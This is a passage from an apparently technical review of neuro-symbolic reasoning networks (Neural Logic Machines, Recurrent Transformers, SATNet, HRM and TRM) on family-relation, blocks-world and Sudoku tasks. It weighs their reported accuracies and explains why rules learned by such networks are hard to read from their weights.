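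The network got still more help in the blocks world. Alongside the main task, it learned from correct answers to predict whether an action was valid or what effect it would have. This auxiliary task counted for a tenth as much as the main one in training, and it gave the network information beyond the reward for finishing. Dong and colleagues also joined each block's representation in the current arrangement to the same block's representation in the target, so the network did not have to discover which objects correspond. They give no results for an agent without this help, so it's hard to know how much of the success depended on it.

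### How often training succeeded

Dong and colleagues trained ten networks for each task, starting from different random weights, and recorded how many "graduated". An agent graduated if it scored 100% on the final exam. A network that learned from correct answers graduated if its training error fell below a threshold, usually one millionth.

| Task | NLM score on the larger test | Runs that graduated, out of 10 |
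|---|---|---|
| Has a father; has a sister; grandparent; path of up to 4 edges; exactly one outgoing edge; exactly two; sorting | 100% | 10 |
| Uncle; next to a red node | 100% | 9 |
| Path of up to 6 edges; path finding | 100% | 6 |
| Blocks world | 100% | 4 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 100% | 2 |

In total, 106 of the 130 runs graduated. Dong and colleagues do not state whether the 100% scores come only from those runs, but they probably do. Six of the ten blocks-world agents failed an exam on 10 to 12 blocks, so an average over all ten is unlikely to be 100% with 50 blocks. The agents that failed may still have been good, because one failed episode out of 3,000 was enough to fail the exam.

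Reporting only successful runs is fine if readers know about it. The exam uses problems of the training sizes, so a user can discard a failed network without testing it on larger problems. But the 100% result then applies only to networks that have passed the exam. Anyone repeating the work should expect to train two or three blocks-world agents to get one that passes, and about five networks for the great-uncle relation.

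Dong and colleagues attribute the difficulty with great-uncles to the data, because few pairs in a family of 20 have that relation. When they trained on families of up to 30 people, the graduation rate rose to 50%. The explanation is plausible, but if this rate also comes from ten runs, the difference between two and five successes could easily be due to chance.

### Did the networks recover the rules?

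According to the paper's abstract, NLMs "can recover lifted rules" after training on small problems. The experiments measured answers and moves, and the results include no rule taken from a trained network. The paper contains nine lines of rules for deciding whether a block should move, but people wrote them to show how complicated the task is. In their conclusion, Dong and colleagues write that "the learned rules of NLMs are implicitly encoded as weights of the neural networks", and leave extracting readable rules to future work. Since they could not check the rules by reading them, they relied on tests, including one in which a blocks-world network solved 100,000 problems without failing.

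Two later papers describe NLMs the same way. According to *Differentiable Logic Machines*, an NLM "cannot provide an interpretable solution after training", and *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* calls an NLM's rules "not explicitly extractable for human readers".

Part of the claim is true by design. An NLM applies the same weights to every choice of objects, so whatever it computes is lifted, even before training. The experiments had to establish whether it had learned the right lifted rule. The tests on larger problems are evidence that it had, because a lifted network can still fail at new sizes. For example, Luo and colleagues trained lifted networks that used sums in place of maximums, and these failed on larger families.

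However, a test can only distinguish rules that give different answers on the test problems. Dong and colleagues used the same random procedure to generate the training and test families. If this procedure gives each person either both parents or none, as their description suggests, then "has a father" and "has a mother" are true of exactly the same people. A network that learned the wrong rule would still score 100% on test families of any size. It would fail only on a family where someone has exactly one recorded parent.

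The sorting agents come closest to showing a recognisable rule. Dong and colleagues' demonstration page has videos of an agent whose solution they describe as very similar to selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into place. The number of swaps supports this description. Selection sort takes the minimum number, 45.5 on average for 50 numbers, while bubble sort, which swaps only neighbours, takes 612.5. But they add in the paper that, with other settings and random seeds, some of the learned algorithms can be interpreted as bubble sort. The same architecture can therefore learn different procedures for the same task. Someone who watches an agent can tell these two apart, but this only interprets what the agent did on particular arrays and does not give the condition that the network computes before each swap.

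### What later experiments add

Several groups have since used NLMs or built on them. Two of the most informative studies are not fully independent of the 2019 paper, because Jiayuan Mao, one of its joint first authors, co-wrote both.

Xiao and colleagues report the same 100% for NLMs trained on families of 20 and tested on families of 100, and also 100% on two added relations among three people. Their results for a sparse version show how much the choice of training examples matters. In one comparison, they trained the network on the grandparent relation using samples of 20 people from a larger family. If the sample grew outwards from a few people to their relatives, accuracy was 100% even when the full family had 2,000 members. If the 20 people were chosen at random, accuracy was 100% for a family of 200, 58% for 500 and zero for 2,000. Random samples from a large family seldom include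 a grandparent, the grandchild and the parent between them, so the training data contained almost no examples of the rule.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the sparse version on large collections of real facts, where it had to judge whether a proposed relation between two entities holds. It outperformed all the earlier methods in their comparison when the test facts involved a part of the collection it had not seen. But when it had to rank the right entity against every other entity in the collection, its scores were close to zero, as were those of two similar methods. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to these networks storing nothing about individual entities. A network that learns only lifted rules cannot distinguish two entities that have the same relations.

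Mao and colleagues tested the link between layers and deduction steps more directly than in their truck-routing experiments. An agent had to pick one object each of types A, B and C, so that A matched B and B matched C. To choose a good A, it had to look two steps ahead, for a matching B that had a matching C. After training with 10 objects, a one-layer network succeeded 20% of the time with 10 objects, 2% with 30 and never with 50, while a two-layer network succeeded every time at all three sizes. This result fits the idea that each layer carries out one step of the deduction, but the evidence still comes from the networks' behaviour.

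Mao and colleagues also analysed six standard planning problems and concluded that a fixed breadth is enough for all of them except Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a cramped warehouse. They also found that only one of the problems, in which a robot with grippers carries objects between rooms, can be solved at every size with a fixed number of layers. The perfect scores of 2019 are therefore not a reason to expect the same on planning problems in general.

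*Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning*, from a separate group at Duke University, trains NLM layers on a sequence of tasks. The tasks share one set of layers, and each has its own small layer on top. For example, "next to a red node" and "next to several red nodes" both depend on finding red neighbours, so a network that has learned the first should need less training for the second. The paper reports that learning later tasks became more efficient, and that in some experiments training on later tasks also improved performance on earlier ones. This suggests that the intermediate predicates contain reusable information, but nobody has written out what they mean.

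The other independent test is the least convincing. *Neuro-Symbolic Sudoku Solver* (Hathidara and Pandey, 2023) trained an NLM by reinforcement learning to fill in Sudoku grids with 3 to 10 empty cells, whereas a published puzzle usually has around 50. The network received three predicates that state whether a digit already occurs in a given row, column or box, rather than the grid itself, so the designers had hand-coded most of the constraint. At each step the network chose an empty cell and a digit, and a separate module checked whether the result was valid. If no digit fitted an empty cell, the module cleared all the filled cells and the network started again.

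On grids with 8 empty cells, the network completed 68% within 80 steps, 92% within 150 and all within 729. Hathidara and Pandey conclude that NLMs can solve Sudoku with 100% accuracy. They compare the network only with an ordinary backtracking program, which needs one step per empty cell. That program takes about half a millisecond, while the network took up to two seconds.

A comparison with random guessing would have been more useful. Suppose a program picks an empty cell and a digit at random at every step, and the checker accepts only the correct digit. Each guess has a one-in-nine chance of being correct, so the program would fill 8 cells within 80 steps about 68% of the time, the same as the trained network. With 3 empty cells and 81 steps, it would succeed more than 99% of the time, compared with the network's 94%. In practice, the program would do somewhat worse, because the checker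 would sometimes accept a wrong digit that leads to a dead end. Even so, scores this close to guessing are weak evidence that the network had learned to use the constraints.

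## How does a Recurrent Transformer learn the constraints of a puzzle?

Hathidara and Pandey's Neural Logic Machine for Sudoku started from predicates that already contained most of the constraint. In *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) instead trained a Recurrent Transformer on pairs of puzzles and solutions, with no information about rows, columns or boxes. It solved 99.5% of the new puzzles in a hard test set. But whatever it learned applies only to a grid of 81 cells, because the network has a separate learned vector for each position.

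### From the grid to a prediction

The network represents each of the 81 cells by a vector of 128 numbers. This vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the cell's content and one for its position. There are ten content vectors, for the nine digits and a blank, and 81 position vectors. A 7 in the top left corner and a 7 in the middle therefore have the same content vector but different position vectors.

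Together, the 81 vectors form a table, H. A block, which consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP, updates this table. The network then applies the same block, with the same weights, to the result. It does this 32 times in training:

```
H(0) = E_tok + E_pos
H(r) = block( H(r−1) )
X(r) = softmax( LayerNorm( H(r) ) · W_out )
```

E_tok and E_pos are the tables of content and position vectors, and H(r) is the table after r repetitions. LayerNorm rescales each cell's vector to a standard size. W_out is a learned table that converts the vector into nine scores, one per digit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The network therefore has a prediction for every cell after every repetition. (The general design allows several different blocks within each repetition, but the main model has only one.)

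For a single attention head, the block computes:

```
Q = LayerNorm(H)·W_Q,   K = LayerNorm(H)·W_K,   V = LayerNorm(H)·W_V
A = softmax( Q·Kᵀ / √128 )
H′ = A·V·W_P + H
block(H) = MLP( LayerNorm(H′) ) + H′
```

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and row i of A contains the weights that cell i places on all 81 cells. The main model has four heads that work in parallel, so a cell can collect information from four different groups of cells. The block adds its results to the old vectors, so information from earlier repetitions can persist.

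Training compares all 32 predictions with the solution. The loss for a cell is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct digit. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.20 for one in nine, the probability of a blind guess. The total loss is the sum over all cells and repetitions, so it is lower if the network reaches the right digit early and keeps it. In testing, Yang and colleagues ran 64 repetitions and used the last prediction. The extra repetitions need no new weights because they reuse the same block.

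The network has 211,328 weights and constants:

| Part | Number |
|---|---|
| Content vectors (10 × 128) | 1,280 |
| Position vectors (81 × 128) | 10,368 |
| Attention layer | 66,048 |
| MLP | 131,712 |
| Normalisation | 768 |
| Output table (128 × 9) | 1,152 |

The repeated block accounts for about 94% of them. A network with 32 different blocks would have about 6.4 million.

### What one repetition could compute

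Some hand-chosen numbers show how attention could carry out a simple solving technique. Suppose nine entries of each position vector encode the cell's row, with a 1 for its own row and 0 for the others. The query and key can copy and scale these entries so that the score is 10 for two cells in the same row and 0 for any other pair. Softmax then puts 99.96% of the weight on the nine cells in the row, or about 0.111 each.

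Suppose also that the value vector has an entry for each digit, with a 1 for the digit in the cell and only zeros for a blank. The average over the row is then 0.111 for each digit in the row and roughly 0 for each missing digit. Two more heads can do the same for columns and boxes. The MLP can then pick out the digits missing from all three averages. If only one digit is left, the cell's vector can change to represent that digit, and the next repetition will use it like a clue.

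A trained network may not work this way, and harder puzzles require more than this kind of elimination. But the example shows that the network has to learn both which cells belong together and what to do with their digits. It also shows why the network needs repetition, since filling one cell may make it possible to fill another. Yang and colleagues describe their network as working this way, gradually predicting more cells as it becomes more certain of others. Their pictures of the attention weights show separate heads concentrating on rows, columns and boxes.

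### Scores on typed puzzles

The main rival was the Recurrent Relational Network, which Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, designed for problems that take many steps of reasoning. It also has a vector for each cell and updates it repeatedly, but a cell exchanges messages only with the 20 others in its row, column or box. The designers supply these connections, 810 pairs in all. In each step, cell j updates its vector h as follows:

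```
m(i,j) = f( h(i), h(j) )
h(j) ← g( h(j), x(j), sum of m(i,j) over all neighbours i )
```

Here x(j) is the cell's original content and position, and f and g are small trained networks that all cells share. The network still has to learn that neighbours can't hold the same digit and how to find a solution. Palm and colleagues trained it for 32 steps with a loss at every step, the method that Yang and colleagues later used. On puzzles with only 17 clues, the network solved 94.1% after 32 steps and 96.6% after 64. A one-step version solved none of them.

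The table gives whole-board accuracy, the share of puzzles in which every cell is correct. It also includes SATNet, a network layer from 2019 that learns a numerical version of logical clauses.

| Network | 31–42 clues | 17–34 clues | 17 clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Transformer | 100% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Recurrent Relational Network | 100% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| SATNet | 98.3% | 6.1% | 0% |

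The networks trained on 9,000 puzzles for the first column and 180,000 for the other two. The Recurrent Transformer matched a network with the grid's layout built in, which suggests it learned the layout from the examples.

There is less evidence that the Recurrent Transformer was better. On the 1,000 puzzles with 17 clues, the two networks differed by one puzzle. On the 18,000 puzzles in the middle column, the Recurrent Transformer failed to solve about 90 and the other network about 198. That gap is too large to attribute to the choice of test puzzles, but Yang and colleagues used one random seed for all their experiments, so another training run might give a different result.

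The networks may also have differed in size. According to the paper's results table, all the Recurrent Transformer's scores came from the model with 211,328 weights, about as many as the 201,194 in the network it was compared with. But the appendix lists eight heads and vectors of 256 numbers for the runs with 180,000 training puzzles. If the MLP grew in proportion, that network had about 816,000 weights.

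The same design can learn other puzzles, such as nonograms. In a nonogram, numbers beside the grid give the size of each group of cells to fill in along a row or column. Networks trained on nonograms solved 97.5% of 7×7 grids and 78.3% of 15×15 grids.

### Learning to read the digits at the same time

In visual Sudoku, the input is 81 pictures of handwritten digits, with 0 standing for a blank. The network has to match each picture to one of the symbols 1 to 9 before it can apply any constraint. This is an example of the symbol grounding problem, which is how a system links what it perceives to the symbols it reasons with.

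The problem is easy if the training data include the right digit for every picture. In the "ungrounded" version, they include the right digits only for the blank cells. These labels still give indirect information about the clues. If a row has one clue and the labels for its eight blanks are 1 to 7 and 9, the clue must be an 8. If a row has three clues, there are six ways to match the pictures to the missing digits, and the network can tell which is right only from the columns, the boxes and other puzzles. So it has to learn the digits and the constraints together, because it needs each to learn the other.

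In 2019, SATNet's designers reported 63.2% accuracy on new visual Sudoku puzzles, but Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* that the labels for the clues had leaked into training. The training procedure compared all 81 cells of the output with the solution, including the clues. This is harmless for typed puzzles, because SATNet copies the clues unchanged to the output. When the clues are pictures, SATNet copies an image classifier's guesses instead, so comparing the output with the solution trains the classifier on the correct label for every clue.

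When Chang and colleagues left the clues out of the comparison, SATNet's accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0% in all ten runs, even on the training puzzles. Its accuracy on typed puzzles stayed at 97.6%. Even when the clues were included and leaked the labels, eight out of ten runs failed completely. In the two that succeeded, the classifier learned the digits from the leaked labels before SATNet started to solve puzzles.

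In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) repaired SATNet by adding a training stage that needs no labels and sorts the pictures into groups before SATNet starts learning the puzzle. The repaired version solved 64.8% of the ungrounded puzzles with 31 to 42 clues. But when Yang and colleagues trained it on 9,000 puzzles with 17 to 34 clues, it solved none.

The Recurrent Transformer needed no separate stage. Yang and colleagues replaced its content vectors with the output of a small image network and calculated the loss only on the blank cells. After training on 9,000 puzzles, the model solved 93.5% of the puzzles in the easier set and 75.6% in the harder one. A Recurrent Relational Network with the same image network scored 0% on both.

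On the harder set, the network began to read digits and solve puzzles at roughly the same time, after about 85 passes through the training data. It eventually read 99.36% of the clues correctly, although the training data contained no labels for them. When Yang and colleagues supplied those labels, the network could read the digits after a single pass, but it solved fewer boards in the end. They suggest this happened because the network had to optimise two things at once.

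They also argue that the network uses the constraints to help it read. On the easier set, it read 99.77% of the clues correctly. At that rate, it would read a board with the average 36.2 clues without error 92.0% of the time, yet it got 93.5% of whole boards right. However, the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the difference is only 15 boards in 1,000. The harder set gives more direct evidence. On about 7 boards in 1,000, the network misread at least one clue but still filled in every blank correctly, so it cannot have worked only from its final reading of the clues.

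### What repetition and position vectors contribute

To find out how much repetition matters, Yang and colleagues trained three versions on only 3,000 of the harder puzzles. A network with 32 separate blocks and a loss on its last output got 17.7% of cells right. With one block repeated 32 times and the same loss, the figure was 46.3%. Adding a loss after every repetition raised it to 76.5%, and the network was still improving. (These are shares of cells, and whole-board accuracy would be much lower.)

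A network with 64 separate blocks, trained on 8,000 puzzles, performed poorly compared with networks that repeated their blocks, even though it had about 12.7 million weights and a loss after every block. This is probably because each separate block has to learn about the constraints for itself, while a repeated block learns from every step of every puzzle. For the networks with repeated blocks, accuracy rose with the number of repetitions in testing, up to 64, and the gains were largest on the hardest puzzles.

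Training without position vectors reduced accuracy on the easier set from 100% to 0%. Without them, all the blank cells start with the same vector. Because attention does not depend on the order of the list, these cells then compute the same query, receive the same average and end up with the same vector after every repetition. The network must therefore put the same digit in all 39 to 50 blanks, so it cannot solve any of these puzzles.

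Palm and colleagues ran a similar test and got a very different result. When they set the row and column information in their trained network to zero, its accuracy on 17-clue puzzles was 96.7%, compared with 96.6% before. The connections between cells already contain the layout, which the designers wrote by hand, so the network did not have to learn it. What the network did learn about two neighbouring cells is close to a lifted rule, because f and g apply in the same way to every pair of neighbours.

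The Recurrent Transformer has to store the layout in its weights, mainly in its 81 position vectors. An explicit row constraint applies to every row alike, whereas the Recurrent Transformer's shared block encourages a uniform procedure but doesn't guarantee one. Training could produce slightly better position vectors for one row than for another. The model also has a separate content vector and separate output weights for each digit, so it could apply a constraint more reliably to 3s than to 7s.

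A trained network also can't process a larger grid. A 16×16 puzzle has 256 cells, and the network has no position vectors for the additional 175 cells and no content vectors or outputs for the seven additional symbols. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a new, larger network for that size. It solved 99.9% of the puzzles in each of two test sets, which averaged 111 and 95 clues. These grids were fairly full, since 95 clues fill 37% of the cells, compared with 21% in the sparsest 9×9 puzzles. The result shows that the design works on a larger puzzle, but it isn't evidence that a rule learned at one size carries over to another. The Neural Logic Machines in the previous section, however, used the same weights for families of 20 and 100.

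### Adding known constraints to the training

People usually know the rules of a puzzle, and Yang and colleagues found a way to use them in training. A Sudoku solution has exactly one of each digit in every row, column and box, so 243 counts must equal 1 (nine digits in each of 27 rows, columns and boxes). For each count, they take the model's probabilities for that digit in the nine cells, round them to 0 or 1, and add them up to get c. The loss is (c − 1)².

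For example, suppose the network gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.8 in one cell of a row, 0.6 in another and very little in the rest. Two probabilities round to 1, so c is 2 and the loss is 1. If none reaches 0.5, c is 0 and the loss is also 1.

Gradient descent can't use this loss directly. A small change in a probability usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero. Yang and colleagues used a known trick called a straight-through estimator, which calculates the slope as if there had been no rounding. In the example with two 7s, the slope is 2(c − 1) = 2 for all nine probabilities, so gradient descent lowers them all. When c is 0, the slope is −2, so it raises them all. The ordinary loss from the solution determines which cell should keep the 7.

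A further loss on the attention weights penalises the network unless each of the 81 cells places most of its attention on cells in its own row, column or box. This gives the network the same list of neighbours that the Recurrent Relational Network has, so it no longer learns the layout only from examples.

When the model was trained on 9,000 of the harder puzzles, adding both losses raised accuracy from 81.9% to 87.0% on typed puzzles and from 75.6% to 83.6% on visual ones. On typed puzzles, adding only one loss gave 86.3% and adding only the other gave 84.4%, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which loss gave which result.

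The constraint losses don't need solutions, so the network can also train on unsolved puzzles. With 4,000 solved puzzles, it reached 62.0% accuracy on typed Sudoku. Adding the constraint losses raised this to 69.2%, and then adding 8,000 unsolved puzzles raised it to 73.3%. Yang and colleagues warn that too many unsolved puzzles can lower accuracy, because the constraint losses outweigh the information from the solutions.

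These losses influence the weights only during training. When the trained network fills in a new grid, nothing prevents it from putting two 7s in the same row. Even with both losses and 9,000 solved puzzles, it got 13% of typed boards wrong.

### Later recursive networks

Later work still applies a small network many times, but to harder puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that puzzles with 17 clues are easier than they look. Seventeen clues can fix a unique solution only if they overlap very little, and this often leaves a direct route to the answer. A better measure of difficulty is how often a good conventional solver has to backtrack after a wrong guess. Their new dataset, Sudoku-Extreme, averages 22 backtracks per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. The usual version has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000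 test puzzles.

Researchers add altered copies of the training puzzles, made, for example, by swapping all the 3s and 7s or exchanging whole bands of the grid. This is another way of supplying knowledge by hand, because the network learns from the copies that digits are interchangeable, which its structure doesn't ensure.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two recurrent modules, each a small Transformer. The fast module updates its state several times, and then the slow module uses the result to update once. After a few of these cycles, the network makes a prediction and training adjusts the weights. This repeats for up to 16 rounds per puzzle, with each round starting from the states the last one produced. HRM has 27 million weights and solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme. The paper's claim of nearly perfect Sudoku performance is based on a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles. An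 ordinary eight-layer Transformer of the same size solved none of the test puzzles when trained on 1,000 puzzles, and only 16.9% when trained on the larger set.

Wang and colleagues based the two speeds on ideas about the brain, but other researchers doubt that this explains HRM's success. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cites an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI collection of abstract grid puzzles. Training over several rounds raised HRM's accuracy on those puzzles from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed design raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a loss after every repetition matters a lot.

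Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network, which refines a working state several times and then uses it to revise the current answer. With 5 million weights, it solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. A larger version with four layers solved 79.5%, and another version, trained only on the last step of each round, solved 56.5%.

The version that reached 87.4% on Sudoku mixes information between cells with an MLP instead of attention. The MLP has fixed weights for the 81 positions, so this version is tied even more closely to one board size than the version with attention, which reached 74.7%.

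In 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged TRM's two states into one. Some entries of this state change at every step, while others average over many steps, and the network reads its answer only from the slow entries. The table compares this model, STRM, with its predecessors and with two other successors whose scores Glass and colleagues cite:

| Network | Whole-board accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
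|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM with attention | 74.7% |
| TRM without attention | 87.4% |
| STRM, 16 rounds | 91.2% |
| STRM, 64 rounds | 96.7% |
| Probabilistic TRM, choosing among many parallel attempts | 98.75% |
| Diffusion-trained network (Drozdova and colleagues) | 99.90% |

The figures are not a strict ranking, because the amount of computation varies and some other high scores depend on more training data. One network's designers reported a score of 97.5% after training it on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles, but it reached only 20.5% when Glass and colleagues trained it on the standard 1,000.

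It is still unclear how much of their structure these networks need. According to Glass and colleagues, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found HRM comparable to recurrent Transformers of similar size that have only one state. Yet TRM's accuracy fell to 71.9% with one state. When Glass and colleagues removed the averaging from STRM, it solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones. These results suggest that two states are unnecessary, but that a slowly changing state helps stop the network from memorising its training puzzles.

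TRM may also memorise its training puzzles. Glass and colleagues trained it twice with a modified procedure. Its accuracy on new puzzles peaked at about 88% in both runs, then fell to 70.0% in one and 84.6% in the other, while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising.

Researchers often used to contrast these small networks with language models. In 2023, Yang and colleagues noted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could not solve Sudoku. Two years later, Wang and colleagues reported 0% on Sudoku-Extreme for language models that write out their reasoning. Both results are out of date and are weak evidence about the language models of 2026. A model that can write and run code also doesn't need to solve the puzzle step by step in text, since a conventional program solves any 9×9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second.

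The newer networks are still limited by board size. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested HRM on other sizes after training it on 9×9 grids. It solved 63.5% of the 9×9 puzzles but none of the much simpler 4×4 ones, and it could not be run on 16×16 or 25×25 grids. The paper proposes a network built to treat all symbols alike, so that swapping two digits in a puzzle swaps them in the answer. This is one part of what a lifted rule would provide.

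## Why can people not read the rules from the weights?

Anyone can print the weights of a trained Neural Logic Machine. Dong and colleagues' grandparent network has at most about 7,000 of them, and together they determine an exact logical rule. But this rule can be far too long to read, and the weights are little help in shortening it. The Recurrent Transformer produces pictures that leave out most of what a reader needs to know, although they look much easier to read.

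### A trained NLM is equivalent to a formula

Dong and colleagues proved that a suitable NLM exists for any set of Horn clauses without circular definitions. Their definitions of the layers are also enough to derive a formula from a trained network.

Each unit can produce only a limited number of different values. In the family tasks, the input consists of the relations son, daughter, father and mother. A first-layer unit that processes pairs of people receives all four relations in both orders, so it has eight inputs that are each 0 or 1. That allows 256 combinations, but only nine can occur in a consistent family. There is one combination if neither person is the other's parent, four if x is the parent of y, depending on their sexes, and four more if y is the parent of x. The unit therefore has at most nine different outputs, whether the family has 20 members or 100.

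The operations between layers don't add new values, because Expand copies values and Reduce takes a maximum or minimum, which is always a value already in the array. The units in the second layer therefore also have a limited number of input combinations and outputs. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. It would fail for the version of Reduce that adds values up, because sums can keep growing with the number of objects.

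The second step is to write a formula for each statement of the form "this predicate has at least the value v". For the input, "father(x,y) is at least 1" is simply father(x,y). The rest follows layer by layer:

```
max over y of p(x,y) ≥ v    means    there is a y with p(x,y) ≥ v
min over y of p(x,y) ≥ v    means    for all y, p(x,y) ≥ v
unit(x,y) ≥ v               means    the inputs form one of the combinations
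                                     for which the unit gives at least v
```

The last line is a finite list of combinations joined by "or". Each combination is a list of statements joined by "and". One such statement is "p has exactly the value 0.27", which means p is at least 0.27 and not at least the next value up. Because the arrays leave out repeated objects, "there is a y" means "there is a y other than x", so the formula also needs a symbol for equality.

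At the last layer, this procedure gives a formula for the network's answer, which is whether the output is at least 0.5. The formula needs at most B variables, where B is the network's breadth, because no array has more than B axes and a variable can be reused once Reduce has removed it. The formula gives the same answer as the network whenever there are at least B objects.

A similar argument works for the agents that sort arrays or move blocks. These networks give every pair of objects a score, and the most likely move is the pair with the highest score. Because the scores have only a limited number of possible values, we can write a formula that is true of a pair when it has the score v and no other pair has a higher one. The argument doesn't cover the version with handwritten digits, in which an image network supplies values anywhere between 0 and 1.

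So a trained NLM with true-or-false inputs contains an exact lifted rule. In principle, a program could write out the rule by following these steps.

### How long the formula can be

The truth table for a single unit could be enormous. Suppose a network of breadth 3 has eight predicates of each arity, as in Dong and colleagues' experiments. In a middle layer, a unit that processes pairs receives 8 expanded one-place predicates, 8 two-place predicates, and 16 values from the maximum and minimum of each three-place predicate. Permute supplies these 32 values for both orders of the pair, so the unit has 64 inputs. Even if every input is 0 or 1, the unit's truth table has 2^64 rows, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

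Most truth tables can be shortened, but some remain too long to read. For example, a unit with 64 inputs, a weight of 10 on each and a constant of −315 computes "at least 32 inputs are true", because the sum is 5 if 32 are true and −5 if 31 are. Writing this as a list of alternatives, each made of inputs joined by "and", requires a separate alternative for every way of choosing 32 of the 64 inputs. One alternative can't cover two different choices, because it would also accept the case where only the inputs common to both are true, and there are fewer than 32 of those. The list therefore has about 1.8 × 10^18 alternatives, which would take a person about 58 billion years to read at one per second.

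This is a worst case, not a measurement of trained weights. A trained unit may give almost all its weight to a few inputs, and a unit that depends on five of them has a truth table with only 32 rows. Many rows of the full table also can't occur, because a minimum can't be 1 when the corresponding maximum is 0. This rules out one in four combinations for each of the 16 pairs of maximum and minimum, which removes 99% of the rows but still leaves 1.8 × 10^17. Dong and colleagues say they preferred small perceptrons partly because they encourage simple learned rules. Small perceptrons do limit the conditions a unit can express, but even the smallest kind, a single sigmoid unit, can express "at least 32 of 64".

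The formulas also get longer with each layer. The blocks-world network has seven layers. Even if each unit depended on only five inputs, and so was easy to describe by itself, replacing every intermediate predicate with its definition could produce a formula with 5^7, or 78,125, mentions of the original predicates.

The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. "At least 32 of the 64 inputs are true" is a short sentence, and it takes 10^18 alternatives only because that form of logic has no way to count. The weights are also a short and exact description of the unit, consisting of 64 numbers and a constant. They are easy to understand in this example because all 64 are equal. If they were 3.1, −0.7, 2.4 and so on, there might be no short sentence that describes the same condition.

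### Different weights, unnamed predicates and values in between

Many different sets of weights give the same rule, so a rule can't be recognised by looking for one particular set. In the blocks example, two units with different weights both computed "moveable". Some changes to the weights also leave every output of the network exactly the same. For example, we can reorder the eight predicates in a group and rearrange the next layer's weights to match. A layer of breadth 3 has four groups, so there are (8!)^4, or about 2.6 × 10^18, ways to order the predicates within them.

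Another way to change the weights without changing the rule is to replace a predicate with its opposite. If all of a unit's weights and its constant change sign, its output changes from p to 1 − p. The next layer can compensate by changing the signs of its weights on that predicate, adjusting its constants, and swapping the maximum and the minimum. With 32 predicates in a layer, there are 2^32 choices of which to replace. Combined with the reorderings, that gives about 10^28 ways to write the same layer. Two training runs could therefore learn the same rule and end up with weights that look unrelated.

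People usually make long rules readable by naming the parts. Dong and colleagues' nine handwritten lines for the blocks world define helper predicates such as "Clear", "Matched" and "HaveUnmatchedBelow", and the last line combines three helpers to decide whether a block should move. They also write the same rule as a single formula without the helpers, which is much harder to follow. Their trained blocks-world network has 168 predicates, 24 in each of its seven layers, and none has a name. A reader would have to guess what each one means, and a guess about a later layer depends on having understood the earlier ones. A predicate also may not match any human concept. For example, it could be true both of blocks that are clear and of blocks that are out of place, with later units separating the two cases.

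A reader might hope to simplify matters by rounding every intermediate value to 0 or 1. But a value in between can carry information that a later unit needs. Consider a unit u with two true-or-false inputs, a weight of 2 on each and a constant of −3, followed by a unit that computes σ(40·u − 6):

| Inputs that are true | u | Next unit | u after rounding | Next unit after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
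| Neither | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.002 |
| One | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Both | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

Judging by its rounded values, u means "both inputs are true". But the next unit uses the difference between 0.05 and 0.27 to compute "at least one input is true", so rounding u changes the answer when exactly one input is true. Rounding the weights instead of the values can also fail, as it did for SATNet.

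### What attention maps show

The Recurrent Transformer doesn't have a lifted formula like an NLM's, because its position vectors belong to 81 particular cells. A table listing its output for each of the 10^81 ways to fill a grid with digits and blanks would describe it exactly, but would be too large to store or read. Its attention weights are more promising because they form an 81 × 81 grid of numbers for each head, which fits in one picture.

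Yang and colleagues trained versions with one to four heads on the easier set of puzzles and drew these pictures. With three or four heads, separate heads attended to the cell's row, column and box. With one or two heads, these patterns merged. Extra heads also made training faster. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can interpret what the network has learned by looking at its attention. For instance, they connect the first line of one map with the rule that a digit occurs exactly once in the top row.

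They are right that this is a real discovery about the network, because the same patterns would be very unlikely to appear by chance.

An attention map shows only where information comes from, but a constraint also determines what the network should do with that information. If a puzzle required every row to contain an odd number of even digits, a cell would need to consult the same neighbours as in Sudoku, so the maps could look identical. The rule that digits in a row must differ has to be in the value vectors, the output table of the attention layer and the MLP. The attention weights come directly from the query and key tables, which contain 33,024 of the network's 211,328 weights and constants.

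The maps also don't show how the network solves a puzzle. After the first repetition, a cell's vector contains information from other cells as well as its own digit. Any two cells in a Sudoku are at most two steps apart, one along the row and one along the column. So after two repetitions, any clue could have affected any cell, and a head that attends to a row may be collecting information about the whole board.

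Yang and colleagues also argue that the loss on the attention weights helped less than the loss on the Sudoku constraints because the network had already learned to attend correctly. This evidence is weak, since their table and text are inconsistent about which loss helped more.

Researchers disagree about how much an attention map can explain. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), who are more cautious than Yang and colleagues, say in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses but reveal only correlations. Their experiments show why it's worth testing a hypothesis formed from a map.

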